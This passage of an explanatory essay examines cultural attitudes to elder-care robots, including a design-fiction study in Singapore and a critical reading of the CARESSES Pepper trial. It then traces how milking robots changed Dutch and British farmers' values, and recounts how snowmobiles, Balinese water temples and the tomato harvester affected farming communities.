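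Participants also disagreed about dignity. Many thought the lifting robot could protect it, because patients would be less exposed and less dependent on other people. Others feared that patients would lose dignity if a machine moved them. The carers at Sakura, in Japan, would have agreed with the second group, but people outside Japan hold that view too.

### Duty to parents in Singapore

Questionnaires with fixed scales can miss what a robot would mean to a family. Many families in Singapore regard filial piety, children's duty to respect and care for their parents, as a central value. Ng, Lee and Wu (2022), in *Unpacking Cultural Perceptions of Future Elder Care through Design Fiction*, studied this value with design fiction, a method in which researchers present an imaginary product as if it were real and see how people respond.

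Researchers made a fake shopping page for a care robot called Rumii, priced at 9,000 Singapore dollars. They also made fake news articles about a 500-dollar grant for buyers and an advertisement promoting the robot as a Chinese New Year gift for parents. Visitors knew the material was fictional. They said whether they would buy Rumii, why, and how it might affect their relationship with their parents.

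Many of the 56 respondents said the robot could do the chores and keep to the daily schedule, while the children provided company and affection. One young woman hoped that if Rumii handled her parents' basic needs, their conversations would involve less nagging. Several respondents didn't want the robot to be too good at empathy, because it might then seem to replace them. These families might welcome the robot less if it were better at conversation.

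Respondents also worried about what their relatives would think. One thought that a robot that checked her parents' vital signs might make them look modern, but one that kept them company would be embarrassing. Another imagined her parents pretending to like the robot so that she wouldn't feel bad about leaving them with it. The older Japanese people who preferred a robot because they didn't want to trouble a carer may have had a similar motive, so the wish not to be a burden can lead people either to choose a robot or to put up with one.

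Ng and colleagues suggest that design fictions from Western countries usually show an individual struggling with a device, whereas in Singapore the relationship is central. They didn't collect answers in a Western country, so they can't show that families there would respond differently. A British daughter, for example, might also feel guilty about giving her mother a robot.

The story may have encouraged the guilt. One fake article mentioned critics who feared that people would "outsource" their parents to robots, and a fake review came from an older person who liked the robot but missed her son. Of the 56 respondents, 44 were women, 37 were aged 25 to 34, and none was over 64. The study is good evidence of how some adult children think about filial piety, but not direct evidence of what their parents want.

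### Differences between people and between tasks

Within Japan, attitudes can differ a good deal by age and sex. Anadolu's *Survey* (2026) reports a Japanese survey in which 47.8% of women in their 60s and 70s would rather take a relationship problem to an AI than to a person, compared with 25.2% of men of the same age. Asking an AI for advice is different from accepting physical care from a robot, so the gap may not be the same for care robots.

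Chiba University also surveyed people in Japan about robots for care at home, and 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 developers gave usable answers (*Survey shows broad openness among users*). People under 65 were the most willing to use a robot, and women were slightly more willing than men. About 80% of the users would share data such as voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share it with robotics companies. Some people could therefore reject a robot that sends recordings to its manufacturer but accept one that sends them to a nurse.

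The task matters too. Cowen reports that Achou and colleagues' respondents were most willing to accept robots for help with mobility, less willing for monitoring, and least willing for communication. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent just one of these tasks to consider, so the differences are unlikely to be due to keener people happening to answer about mobility.

Other studies found partly different orders of preference. Ajaykumar and Huang (2023), in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, interviewed older people where they lived and also found that they preferred physical help to social help, though their needs and limits varied widely. In the Orix Living survey, around two thirds of both men and women would want a device that supports their movements. But conversation robots were more popular than monitoring sensors, at 39.2% against 33.1% among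 women.

*Between Fear and Trust* (2022) describes recent studies in which older adults were more open to reminders and communication than to intimate physical help such as bathing. This need not contradict the preference for physical help, because that term covers both a frame that steadies someone on the stairs and a robot that bathes her, which requires her to undress. A person could sensibly want the frame, refuse the bathing robot and have no strong opinion about a machine that reminds her to take her pills.

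People's views of a robot also depend on their role. Help with mobility was the most popular use of robots among Achou and colleagues' respondents, but carers at Sakura rejected Hug, which was supposed to provide it. The respondents were thinking about being lifted in a future home, while the carers had to work with the machine. Most of the respondents had probably never lived in a nursing home and might change their minds if they did, but the carers' objections don't show that they would.

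### How CARESSES adapts Pepper

The CARESSES project, run by universities in Britain, Italy, Sweden and Japan, tried to make the Pepper robot culturally competent. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea from nursing, where cultural competence means meeting people's cultural and communication needs. For example, a nurse might ask how a patient wants to be addressed, or notice that he doesn't like to undress in front of a woman.

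The team gave Pepper separate knowledge bases for English, Indian and Japanese culture, each containing greetings and topics that people from that culture are likely to value. Researchers enter the culture a resident identifies with, and Pepper uses it to choose its first greeting and topics. It might wave to an English resident and then bring up football, Hollywood films or the Second World War. If she likes a topic, Pepper can offer a related video, some music or a memory game.

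Later, Pepper corrects these guesses. If the resident says she doesn't like football, it remembers and brings up other sports. It also applies what it learns to related topics. If an English resident turns out to like sumo wrestling, Pepper raises its estimate that she will enjoy other parts of Japanese culture.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each topic in the English knowledge base appeals to six in ten English residents, and each topic from a general list appeals to three in ten. To find a topic a resident likes, Pepper would need 1.7 attempts on average with the English list and 3.3 with the general one, so the cultural knowledge would save one or two awkward questions. If the robot remembers the answers, its first guesses matter less over time, unless they put the resident off talking to it.

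The team also built a less adapted Pepper for comparison. It had no information about the resident's culture, drew on a smaller general knowledge base, and might bow to an English resident or ask whether he liked Bollywood films. It stored individual answers but did not apply them to related topics. In both versions, the personal corrections began only in the second week.

### What the trial found

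Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the trial in 2019 in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Residents with severe dementia could not take part, so the participants were healthier than most people at Sakura. Of the 33 who completed the trial, 15 identified mainly with English culture, 15 with Indian culture and 3 with Japanese culture. The researchers had assigned participants at random, and 12 of the 33 had the adapted Pepper, 11 had the less adapted one and 10 had only their usual care.

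Each resident with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours each over two weeks. Pepper stayed in one place and talked, played music and games, showed videos and made calls to relatives. The table gives average scores before and after the two weeks, except for perceived cultural competence, which the researchers measured after one week and again at the end.

| Measure | Adapted Pepper | Less adapted Pepper | Usual care |
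|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional well-being (0–100) | 83.0 to 89.3 | 74.2 to 74.9 | 82.8 to 67.6 |
| Freedom from emotional limits on activities (0–100) | 86.1 to 90.3 | 87.9 to 60.6 | 73.3 to 53.3 |
| Loneliness (8–32, lower is better) | 14.9 to 14.3 | 18.8 to 17.2 | 15.7 to 16.5 |
| Perceived cultural competence (0–28) | 20.8 to 22.4 | 19.5 to 21.3 | no robot |

The main positive result is that emotional well-being changed more favourably with the adapted Pepper than with usual care (p = 0.019). Most of the difference came from a 15-point fall among the ten people without a robot, while those with one rose by 6 points. The standard deviation under usual care more than doubled, from 12.7 to 30.0, which suggests that a few people got much worse. The trial may have caused some of this decline. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that residents who wanted a robot might have been upset to see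 their neighbours get one.

This was also the only one of 12 outcomes to show a statistically significant difference between the adapted Pepper and usual care. If the robot had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 46%. The outcomes are related, so that figure is only a rough guide.

Even if the improvement was real, comparing the adapted Pepper with usual care can't show that cultural fit caused it. The residents with a robot also had something new to do, up to 18 hours of entertainment and extra attention from researchers, so any Pepper might have cheered them up. Comparing the two versions of the robot rules out most of the other explanations, because the residents with the less adapted Pepper had all of this too, and neither they nor the staff knew which version they had.

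The evidence on that comparison is weak. Emotional well-being rose by 6.3 points with the adapted Pepper and by 0.7 with the other, but the first group also started almost nine points higher. None of the paper's tables reports a test of one robot against the other. The discussion presents p = 0.065 for total mental health as a comparison between the robots, but the table gives the same figure for the adapted Pepper against usual care.

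The result most favourable to cultural fit comes from a measure of how far emotional problems limited people's activities. Scores fell sharply with the less adapted Pepper and rose slightly with the adapted one, and the paper reports that the difference between the robots was close to significant (p = 0.066). But the measure has only three yes-or-no questions, so the whole fall among the 11 people with the less adapted Pepper amounts to nine of 33 answers changing for the worse.

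Residents gave the two robots similar scores for cultural competence, with final averages of 22.4 out of 28 for the adapted robot and 21.3 for the less adapted one. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 points in favour of the less adapted robot to 4 in favour of the adapted one. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that the adapted Pepper's scores improved more in the second week, but their table shows a rise of 1.6 points for the adapted robot and 1.8 for the other.

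The groups were too small to settle the question. A trial needs about 64 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which would be a respectable effect. This trial had only three Japanese residents spread over three groups, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the Japanese knowledge base works.

A larger trial with the same two robots still couldn't show whether cultural knowledge made the difference. The adapted Pepper also had more to talk about and applied what it learned to related topics, and either advantage could make it better company. A fairer comparison would be a robot that had an equally large knowledge base and learned in the same way, but didn't know the resident's culture. Another useful comparison would be a Pepper whose operator had spent ten minutes asking the resident's daughter what her mother likes.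 If that robot did as well as the adapted one, homes could do without the cultural knowledge base.

### Does cultural adaptation stereotype people?

A robot that talks about football because a resident is English is using a stereotype. She may hate football, and even if she loves it, she may not like being treated as a typical member of a group. A widower who came to England from Gujarat in 1972 and has followed Leicester City for fifty years could reasonably be annoyed if a robot started by talking about Bollywood.

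Defenders of CARESSES can reply that the robot asks before it assumes anything, and then adapts to the person. Human carers also start with guesses, and a good carer drops them quickly. This reply is fair, but it would be stronger if Pepper had begun to adapt to individuals before the second week of the trial. Until then, residents with the culturally adapted Pepper got the cultural profile without the personal corrections.

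Correction also depends on honest answers. A resident may tell Pepper she likes a topic just to be polite, or because she didn't catch the question. The adapted robot then applies her answer to related topics, so one polite yes could lead it to keep bringing up sumo and samurai films. A carer would probably see from her face that she wasn't interested. The robot also can only correct guesses that come up in conversation. If the Japanese knowledge base led it to avoid a subject, a resident who wanted to discuss that subject might never get the chance to say so.

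However, a robot that hasn't been adapted to a culture still reflects cultural assumptions. Londoño and colleagues describe research showing that designers build in assumptions about how close to stand, how to speak and who should take the lead. Because much of the industry is in a few rich countries, those countries' habits can become everyone's default. The less adapted Pepper, for example, still had to greet people somehow, and neither a bow nor a wave is culturally neutral.

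The harm from a wrong guess depends on what the robot is guessing about. If Pepper offers the wrong music, the resident can ask for something else. It would be more serious if the robot wrongly assumed that an Indian resident wanted her son to make her medical decisions, or that a Japanese resident would never want a man to wash her. On matters like these, designers have good reason to make the robot ask, or to leave the question to a person, however accurate the cultural profile is on average.

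### What counts as a culture?

CARESSES defined culture very coarsely, with three knowledge bases for three nationalities, although residents chose which one they mainly identified with. "Indian" covers well over a billion people with many languages and religions, and the Indian residents in the trial all lived in care homes in England. At Sakura, the manager had wanted Pepper to sing local songs. A Japanese knowledge base might have included the national anthem but not the songs that residents there had learned at school.

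Some researchers think designers shouldn't start from nationality. According to Londoño and colleagues, Marchesi and others found that people's individual cultural values predicted better than their nationality how far they included robots socially. A designer would then ask whether a resident cares a lot about family duty or prefers to do things alone, and wouldn't need to know her nationality. But Li and colleagues found that people in China and the United States expected different degrees of initiative from a robot. Nationality can still be a useful clue when the designer knows nothing else, provided the robot stops relying on it once it has more information about the resident.

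A more basic dispute is whether culture is something fixed that robots have to fit. Selma Šabanović, who studies how people and robots interact, argued in a 2014 article that engineers and officials partly created Japan's "robotics culture". In her account, they chose certain traditions to explain why robots belonged in Japan, built robots that matched the explanation, and presented those robots as expressions of Japanese culture. If she is right, designers who try to fit a robot to Japanese culture also help shape what people later take that culture to be.

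People's expectations can also change without an engineer's help. One young woman in Singapore thought her parents would be disappointed if she bought them Rumii, but that they might accept it if many of their friends had one. A knowledge base that recorded only the disappointment would soon be out of date. If their friends started buying the robots, a designer would still need to find out whether her parents now liked the idea or merely felt they could no longer object.

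## How have milking robots changed what farmers value?

Dairy farmers have used milking robots since 1992, long enough for their ideas about good farming to change along with the machines. This makes it hard to judge a robot by what its users value, because a farmer may value different things before and after buying one.

### How a milking robot works

In the 1980s Dutch researchers tried out automatic milking before they had a robot. They put a milking machine beside a feeding station, and students took the robot's place day and night, attaching the cups whenever a cow came to eat. Researchers also found that cows would not come regularly just to be milked, so the commercial machines give them feed. A milking now goes roughly like this:

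1. The cow walks into a stall that holds one animal. On some farms she comes when she likes, while on others one-way gates steer her past the robot.
2. The robot identifies her by her radio tag, and the computer checks when she last gave milk. If she has come back too soon in the hope of more feed, the robot can turn her away.
3. The robot gives her an individual ration, cleans her teats, finds them with a laser or similar sensor, and attaches a cup to each.
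4. Each cup comes off when the milk from its quarter of the udder runs low.
5. The computer records how much milk each quarter gave and checks for signs of mastitis, an inflammation of the udder.
6. The system alerts the farmer if a cow is overdue, her milk is abnormal or the machine has broken down. The farmer then decides whether to fetch her, examine her or call the vet.

One robotic milking stall serves about 60 cows. The average Dutch dairy farm has 110 cows and the equivalent of 1.6 full-time workers, according to *Sectorfiche Melkvee* (2026), a sector profile by the Dutch farmers' organisation LTO. A farm of that size would need two stalls.

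### Uptake, work, milk and health

About a third of Dutch dairy farms have milking robots. In 2023, 9,510 of the country's 14,239 dairy farms used conventional parlours, according to *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie* (2024), an article in the Dutch dairy publication Melkvee. That leaves 4,729 with robots. In 2018, just over 4,000 of nearly 17,500 farms had them, or almost a quarter (Melkvee, *Populariteit melkrobot blijft toenemen*, 2018). The share rose partly because other farms closed. If there were still 17,500 dairy farms, the same 4,729 would make up only 27%, close to the share Kaarlenkaski reports for Finland in 2021.

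More farmers are switching to milking robots. In Veeteelt's *Puzzelen met melkrobots in bestaande stallen* (2025), a robot specialist at the feed company ForFarmers says they are doing so because of a good milk price, less labour and more milk per cow. Melkvee reports that Dutch farms with robots get an average of 250 kg more milk per cow than farms that milk twice a day, which is about 3% if a typical cow gives around 9,000 kg a year. More frequent milking probably explains some of this, but farmers who buy robots may also have had better cows to start with.

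It is less clear how much labour the robots save. The Dutch researcher de Koning lists less work and a better social life for farm families among the main benefits, but notes that management and checking replace part of the manual work. One post on a Dutch farmers' forum described an analysis of a farm where a robot would have saved no labour, because the farmer would have had to plan more strictly and keep fetching reluctant cows. A single post can't show what happens on most farms, but it suggests that the saving depends on how willingly the cows go to the robot.

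The evidence on cows' health is mixed. Early results from commercial farms showed slightly worse milk quality, though well within the limits beyond which dairies impose penalties, and no harm to the cows' body condition, feet or teats. Later findings conflict. The outcome probably depends on the farm and the farmer, so a farmer can't tell from an average whether his own cows will be healthier.

### Freedom for the individual cow

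*Animal Deliberation* (Driessen, 2014) includes a study of Dutch milking robots by Driessen, a philosopher, and Heutinck, a researcher who had worked on robots and grazing. They argue that the robot and the ethics of dairy farming developed together, drawing on interviews, visits to farmers' network meetings, trade magazines and farmers' web forums.

In a milking parlour, the farmer decides when to milk, and few people would think worse of him for that if he brings the cows in calmly and on time. A milking robot works well only if most cows come to it by themselves. Once farmers could let each cow choose when to be milked, giving her that choice became part of treating her well. One forum user called cows' freedom to walk in or out the pinnacle of animal welfare, and asked whether people don't want to choose for themselves too. As early as 2000, *Respect for animal autonomy in bioethical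 analysis* assessed the machines mainly by how they affected cows' freedom of behaviour.

The idea of a good farmer changed as well. In 2007 Heutinck and Driessen wrote that good farming was moving from caring for animals towards "allowing the animals to take good care of themselves".

A cow who comes to the robot for the feed can still be choosing to be milked, just as people who accept an invitation because of the dinner still choose to go. The claim that cows choose is weaker when a cow stays away, because someone then fetches her or, if she keeps staying away, may sell her. In 2004 a Dutch trade magazine described a farmer who went back to a parlour after up to a fifth of the herd refused to use the robot. In 2010 a Dutch vet began operating on udders so that the robot could connect to them. The operation saved those cows from slaughter, although it was illegal.

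### Culling, grazing and knowing the cows

Holloway, Wilkinson and Bear found similar tensions in Britain when they interviewed 24 farmers, half with robots and half with parlours, for *Robotic milking technologies and renegotiating situated ethical relationships on UK dairy farms*. Manufacturers suggested the robot owners, who then suggested neighbours with parlours, so the study may have missed dissatisfied customers.

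Simon, a Yorkshire farmer with 120 cows, bought milking robots in 2006 after he had trouble finding staff. He decided against one-way gates because he wanted his cows to express themselves. Two of them would not go to the robot unless somebody took them. They weren't lame and they gave plenty of milk, but they lay in their stalls and let it drip out. Simon called them lazy. Another farmer sold five or six cows because he thought they couldn't cope with having to decide when to be milked, which he compared to people going to work.

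Farmers who milk in a parlour expect a cow to wait until they take her there, but those who use a robot may call her lazy if she doesn't go to it on her own. Farmers culled cows long before robots, often for low yields, but with robots they also began to cull cows for this behaviour. Holloway and colleagues note that breeding companies had begun to sell semen from bulls whose daughters should suit the machines.

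Many of the farmers found grazing an even harder question. Cows in distant fields are less likely to come back to be milked, so many farmers who used to graze their cows keep them indoors all year once they have a robot. Simon said this let him control their diet, avoid stomach upsets and save the time spent fetching them. Another farmer argued that on a wet and windy day his cows were better off inside than standing in the corner of a field.

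These may be good reasons, but most applied equally when the same farmers sent their cows out to graze. This suggests that the robot changed the practice first and some of the reasons came later. Changes in the cows may also be part of the explanation, since breeders have raised milk yields so much that a modern cow may not be able to meet her needs from grass alone.

Farmers can combine robots with grazing. One of the British farmers did, and his cows skipped and bucked when he rounded them up. He had never seen adult cows do that when he milked in a parlour and their udders were uncomfortably full by the time he fetched them. Between 2008 and 2010, Driessen joined meetings of a Dutch network that was testing a mobile robot in the pasture. Its members had to stop the cows from ruining the grass at the exit and make sure they ate enough and came to be milked in time. Van den Pol, who reviewed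 grazing in north-west Europe, thinks that grazing for part of the day works well on the whole, but that the decision to graze ultimately depends on the farmer's personal motives.

The British farmers also disagreed about how to know a cow. David, who milks around 300 in a parlour in North Yorkshire, avoids robots partly because he thinks a good stockman knows his animals by looking at them. His cows come in for milking in much the same order every day, so if one that is usually near the front is near the back, he suspects something is wrong. A robot owner might notice the same problem on a screen as a fall in the cow's milk yield. One farmer who had used both systems said a robot could detect mastitis but not whether a cow was bright and alert.

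Researchers could test which method finds sick cows sooner by asking vets to examine the same herds and counting the cases each method missed. But even if the screen did better, David would lose something by switching, because he recognises every cow, gives them nicknames and enjoys their odd habits.

Some farmers with milking robots used the time they saved to watch their cows eat, walk and rest, whereas a milker in a parlour sees mainly udders and back legs. One farmer with a parlour, who said he wasn't very keen on cows, called this madness because he saw no point in automating a job just to stand in the cowshed.

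The interviews don't show that owning a robot changed any particular farmer's mind. People who like computers and dislike herding may have been more likely to buy one, and in 1998 a Dutch farming magazine ran a headline about finding customers who suited the robot. Because Driessen and Heutinck's material covers many years, it is better evidence that farmers as a group came to talk differently about cows, but it doesn't show which farmers changed their minds and which already thought that way and were the first to buy.

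### The "good farmer"

Changes like these affect farmers' reputations as well as their routines. The social scientist Rob Burton argued in 2004 that farmers judge one another partly by what they can see from the road or over the hedge. Straight rows, clean fields and healthy animals take skill, so neighbours see them as signs of a "good farmer". That reputation earns a farmer respect, and may make it easier to borrow a machine or get help at harvest.

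Burton used this idea to explain why some farmers were reluctant to accept payments for managing land for wildlife. The money might make up for the lost crop, but an overgrown field edge gave them little chance to show their skill, since a careless farmer could produce one too.

New machines can also make an old sign of skill useless. Once a tractor can steer itself, straight rows no longer show the driver's skill. A milking robot threatens David's standing in a similar way. People had told him he would never manage so many cows, and he is proud that he does it without looking at a screen. If his neighbours came to judge farmers by how well they used data, he would have to start again as a beginner.

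Robot owners have other ways to show their skill. Passers-by can't see cows that stay indoors, but Simon has had study tours of thirty or forty people in his shed. High yields can also make a farm well known. The Van der Mark family in Friesland averaged 15,146 kg of milk per cow with 115 cows and two robots, which Melkvee reports as the highest ever measured for a single farm.

Farmers also have their own ideas about what kind of farmer to be. Resource's *Farms take many ethical dilemmas in their stride*, an article on Driessen's research, describes organic farmers who wanted to stop dehorning their cattle even though the cows might then injure one another. They rearranged their barns so that the cows got in each other's way less. Driessen thought the farmers were asking what kind of farmer they wanted to be, a more complex question than how to meet welfare requirements.

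A farmer deciding whether to buy a milking robot faces the same question, and what his neighbours admire may not be good for him. He could buy one to look modern and then miss the milking, or he could wear out his shoulders because he kept milking the cows himself to look like a proper stockman.

### Benefit or adjustment?

Suppose that in 2005 a farmer thinks good farmers handle every cow every day. He buys a milking robot, and by 2010 he thinks good farmers leave their cows in peace. The robot made his farming worse by his 2005 values but better by his 2010 values. A manufacturer that surveys customers only after they have bought the machine will get good results for any robot that changes their values in its favour.

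Henk may once have thought that his cows liked being handled, and then seen how calm they were without it. Many of the British farmers with robots said that their cows had become calmer, and Simon's now ignored a shed full of visitors. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both, and Henk, unlike David, has farmed both ways. If this reading is right, Henk's approval is good evidence that the robot benefited him, and his earlier view rested partly on a mistake about cows.

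But Henk may only have adjusted to his situation. He has borrowed money and rebuilt his shed around the robot, so it would be painful to conclude that he had chosen badly. Manufacturers told the British researchers that the robot required a new philosophy of farming, and accepting that philosophy gives a buyer a reason to approve of his purchase. If Henk had few other ways to stay in business, his new view may be an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to poor or restricted options.

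The calm herd is also weaker evidence than it looks. If Henk sells the cows that can't cope with the robot, the rest will be calmer on average even if the robot calmed none of them. Similarly, farmers who did badly with a robot may have sold up before anyone interviewed them. Earlier farm machines harmed some communities even though they pleased the farmers who stayed in business.

The theories of well-being treat adjustment differently. For a hedonist, it doesn't matter why Henk is content, as long as he stays content. A desire theorist has to decide whether what Henk wanted in 2005 still counts. A list theorist may think he has lost a valuable relationship with his animals, even if he no longer misses it. Whichever theory is right about Henk, his cows' well-being depends on their health and how they live, not on whether he has changed his mind or calls their way of life freedom.

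The clearest benefits are those Henk would have recognised both before and after he bought the robot, such as less pain in his shoulders or breakfast with his children. If the robot wears out and he buys another when he could afford a parlour, he is probably not just making the best of a bad purchase. But he may prefer what he is used to, like the Californian electricity customers who mostly chose the service they already had.

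Henk's description of the loss can also be informative. If he misses the morning milking but would not go back to it, he has probably weighed what he lost against what he gained. If he can't remember what he ever liked about it, he may have adjusted to losing it.

The best evidence would come from interviewing the same farmers before they bought a robot and again several years later, including those who gave it up. National totals can't show how many farmers gave up their robots, because the total stays the same if one farm removes its robot and another installs its first.

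Milking robots have probably served some values that many owners already held and changed others. Most farmers would have wanted freedom from fixed milking times all along, but the belief that cows are better off without much handling may come more from having bought a machine that works that way.

### Robots that weed and pick

Robots that weed and pick are at an earlier stage than milking robots. LINK Magazine's *AI en robotisering* (2026) reports the Dutch bank ABN AMRO's view that capacity, usability and cost still limit their large-scale use.

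van der Burg, Giesbers and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical aspects of AI robots for agri-food*, interviewed 33 experts about robots that collect manure, weed, harvest and process food. Interviewees cared about efficiency, safety, fairness and enjoyable work, but they disagreed about how robots would affect these. Some thought it fair to replace migrant workers with robots and others thought it unfair. They also disagreed about what makes farm work enjoyable. One arable farmer said that a robot that needed constant monitoring would be a bad robot. The robot owners in Britain who chose to spend their spare time watching cows wanted something different from automation.

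Only six of the 33 were farmers or growers, while 13 worked on developing or making robots. The study is therefore better evidence of what people in the industry expect than of how growers' values change. Van der Burg and colleagues recommend dividing the work between people and robots in whatever way helps them collaborate best. That sounds sensible for a grower who likes pruning and hates weeding, but the milking robot has changed which tasks farmers regard as part of good farming, so a division that suits growers today may not suit them in ten years.

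Growers can start to adjust before they have a robot. The social scientists Legun and Burch studied apple growers in New Zealand, where a project was designing orchard robots with potential users. They describe growers preparing for robots they could not yet buy. A machine can reach apples more easily on trees trained flat along wires than on bushy ones, and a grower who plants flat trees will have them for many years. By the time the robot goes on sale, she may welcome it because it suits her orchard, though she might have refused it when she had her old trees.

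Neighbours' opinions could affect crop robots as well. If a weeding robot leaves harmless weeds, the yield may be the same, but the field will look badly kept to anyone driving past. If enough growers used the robot, a few weeds might come to look like a sign of careful farming. To find out later whether growers had learned something about weeds or only got used to them, researchers would need to ask growers about weeds now, while most still weed in other ways.

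## Can a better farm tool leave people worse off?

Farmers who stay in business may be pleased with a machine that drove their neighbours out of farming or replaced their labourers. Three cases from before farm robots show how a tool can do its job better and still harm people: the snowmobile in Finnish reindeer herding, new ways of growing rice in Bali, and the mechanical tomato harvester in California.

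These earlier cases show some of the ways farm tools can cause harm, but not whether a milking robot or a weeding robot will. They also aren't a fair sample of farm tools, since scholars studied them partly because something went wrong.

### Snowmobiles among the Skolt Sámi

The Skolt Sámi are a small indigenous people in the far north of Europe. When Finland lost part of their home territory to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, many moved to Sevettijärvi in north-eastern Finland, where they kept herding reindeer. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto did fieldwork there in 1958–59 and again in 1967, so he saw the community before and after it adopted snowmobiles.

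*Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions* (Müller-Wille and Pelto, 1971) describes how snowmobiles changed herding in the nearby Kaldoaivi district. Herders used to travel by reindeer sled and on skis, and stayed out with their animals for weeks at a time. They could arrange only one or two main roundups a season. With snowmobiles, eight to ten riders searched the district for scattered reindeer, drove them to an agreed ridge and went home for the night. After several days they had a herd of 1,000 to 1,500 to take to the corral. In the 1968–69 season, herders with about 40 snowmobiles gathered 5,110 reindeer for six roundups and sold 1,750 of them.

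A snowmobile cost $1,000 to $1,400 in 1969, plus fuel and repairs. Wealthy herders bought theirs first. According to Müller-Wille and Pelto, this gave them an advantage, and the others had to either take on a severe financial burden or drop out. A poor herder could not carry on as before, because herding was a joint activity. Helander-Renvall, in *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology*, notes that working on skis became harder as more people drove snowmobiles. Owners needed bigger herds to pay for their machines, but they also slaughtered more animals, and some gradually ended up with too few.

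The reindeer also became wilder, because they saw less of their owners and the noise of the engines frightened them. Tim Ingold, an anthropologist who worked in Sevettijärvi in the early 1970s, called the result "predatory pastoralism". As Ian Whitaker explains in a review of Ingold's *The Skolt Lapps Today* (1976), many owners had so little contact with their reindeer that they had to hunt them. Marking calves also became harder, and a family could lose an unmarked calf to the common stock of the local herding association or to someone who took it illegally.

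In 1951 every Skolt household in Sevettijärvi lived partly from reindeer. By 2002 only 25% of the 220 Skolt Sámi there took part in herding, according to *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi* (Itkonen, 2018). But these figures don't show how many people gave up herding because of snowmobiles, or how their lives went afterwards. Some may have found easier or better-paid work.

Itkonen also blames the Finnish state, which began to subsidise larger herds after Finland joined the European Union in 1995 and gave nothing to owners of fewer than 80 reindeer. About 85% of the Sevettijärvi herders objected to that policy. The policy can't explain why people left before 1995, but it made staying harder for small owners.

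Snowmobiles did not always cause the change to looser herding. For *Transitions in herd management of semi-domesticated reindeer in northern Finland*, Helle and Jaakkola (2008) interviewed elderly herders in six areas. In the three southern areas, herders had stopped watching their animals closely by the end of the Second World War, long before snowmobiles arrived. They had watched the reindeer to protect them from predators, stop them straying and keep them out of the hay. Helle and Jaakkola suggest that this work stopped being worthwhile as these threats faded. In the north, snowmobiles replaced close herding in the 1960s.

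Stammler argues in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?* that the same machine did not transform life in the Russian tundra as it had in Finland. Nakada (2021) studied four cases of forest reindeer herding in Sakha, Siberia, and also concludes that the Skolt outcome did not follow everywhere.

Helander-Renvall objects to accounts that treat people as passive recipients of technology. The Kaldoaivi herders experimented with the snowmobile, shared what they learned and used their knowledge of snow and terrain to drive it well. Young herders were especially keen, and faster roundups gave herders more time with their families. But these gains went mainly to people who could afford to stay in herding.

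### Water temples in Bali

Bali is warm and wet enough for farmers to plant rice at any time of year. Farmers whose fields share a water source belong to an association, or *subak*, and groups of subaks hold ceremonies at water temples. The ceremonies set a calendar for planting and leaving the fields fallow. According to Rethink.earth, this calendar also shared out the water and controlled pests. When neighbouring subaks harvested together and then flooded their fields, the pests had nothing to eat over a wide area.

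In the 1970s the Indonesian government promoted new varieties of rice that ripened faster and produced more grain, along with fertiliser and pesticides. It urged farmers to plant as often as they could, and many stopped following the temple calendar. Neighbouring fields were then at different stages of growth, so pests could move from one to the next. Farmers also no longer had a shared schedule for water use. They lost part of their harvests to pests and water shortages, and by the 1980s yields were falling, according to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre.

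The American anthropologist Stephen Lansing suspected that the loss of the temple calendar was partly to blame. He told development officials that the temples managed water and pests, but the officials carried on with their plan. In 1987 he and the ecologist James Kremer began work on a computer simulation to test the idea.

Lansing and Kremer modelled 172 subaks along two rivers. The program calculated month by month how much water reached each subak, how its rice grew and how pests spread between fields. They mainly varied how many subaks followed the same planting schedule, from each subak choosing its own to the whole area planting together.

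If every subak plants separately, demand for water is spread out, but pests always have a crop nearby to eat. Planting together starves the pests during the fallow period, but then every subak needs water at once. In Lansing and Kremer's simulation, which used historical rainfall data, harvests were best when subaks shared a schedule in groups about as large as the real temple groups. *SBE Nuggets*, published by the US National Science Foundation, which funded the work, reports that the temple system did far better than the government's policy.

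In another experiment, they gave each subak a random schedule and let it copy any neighbour that had a better harvest. Over repeated harvests, neighbouring subaks formed groups with shared schedules, much like those of the real temples, and average yields rose. Lansing found it "almost impossible not to grow" such a network. *Ritual as Feedback in Bali*, a blog article, says that officials at the Asian Development Bank, which had supported the new methods, were sceptical until they saw the model.

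Other anthropologists dispute what the simulation shows about history. Stefan Helmreich objected that it left out kings, colonial rule and the modern state. Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin argued that Balinese rulers were much more involved in temples and irrigation than Lansing allowed. The simulation shows that farmers could have created the network by copying one another, but not that they did. Even if these critics are right, the shared calendar could still have controlled pests, because pests starve in an empty field no matter who set the schedule.

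A more serious difficulty is that the brown planthopper, which destroys rice, also caused heavy losses on Java, where there was no such temple network. Insecticides had killed the spiders and other animals that ate the planthopper, and in 1986 the Indonesian government banned the use of 57 insecticides on rice. So the pest outbreaks in Bali probably had several causes. The water shortages are easier to connect with the loss of the calendar, because spraying couldn't have made too many farmers want water in the same week.

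The new rice also helped Indonesia, which had been one of the world's biggest rice importers, grow enough for itself by the mid-1980s. Farmers could plant the new varieties and still follow the temples' shared schedule, as many Balinese farmers later did.

### The tomato harvester in California

In the early 1960s, labourers picked California's canning tomatoes by hand. Engineers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the whole plant and shook off the fruit, while a plant breeder there produced a tougher tomato that ripened all at once. Within about a decade machines harvested almost the entire crop. Growers planted 130,000 acres of tomatoes in 1960 and 270,000 in 1977.

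Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated that public and private spending on developing the harvester had brought society a gross return of about 1,000%. That figure leaves out the wages that pickers lost, but Schmitz and Seckler calculated that the return would still have been highly favourable if the pickers had been compensated. The economist Vernon Ruttan later listed their results as yearly rates of return of 37–46% without compensation and 16–28% if workers had received half of their lost earnings. These rates use a different measure from the 1,000%, but they show how much of the apparent return depended on leaving out the pickers' lost wages.

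Nobody paid the pickers anything. Schmitz and Seckler explain that they had no organisation to demand it.

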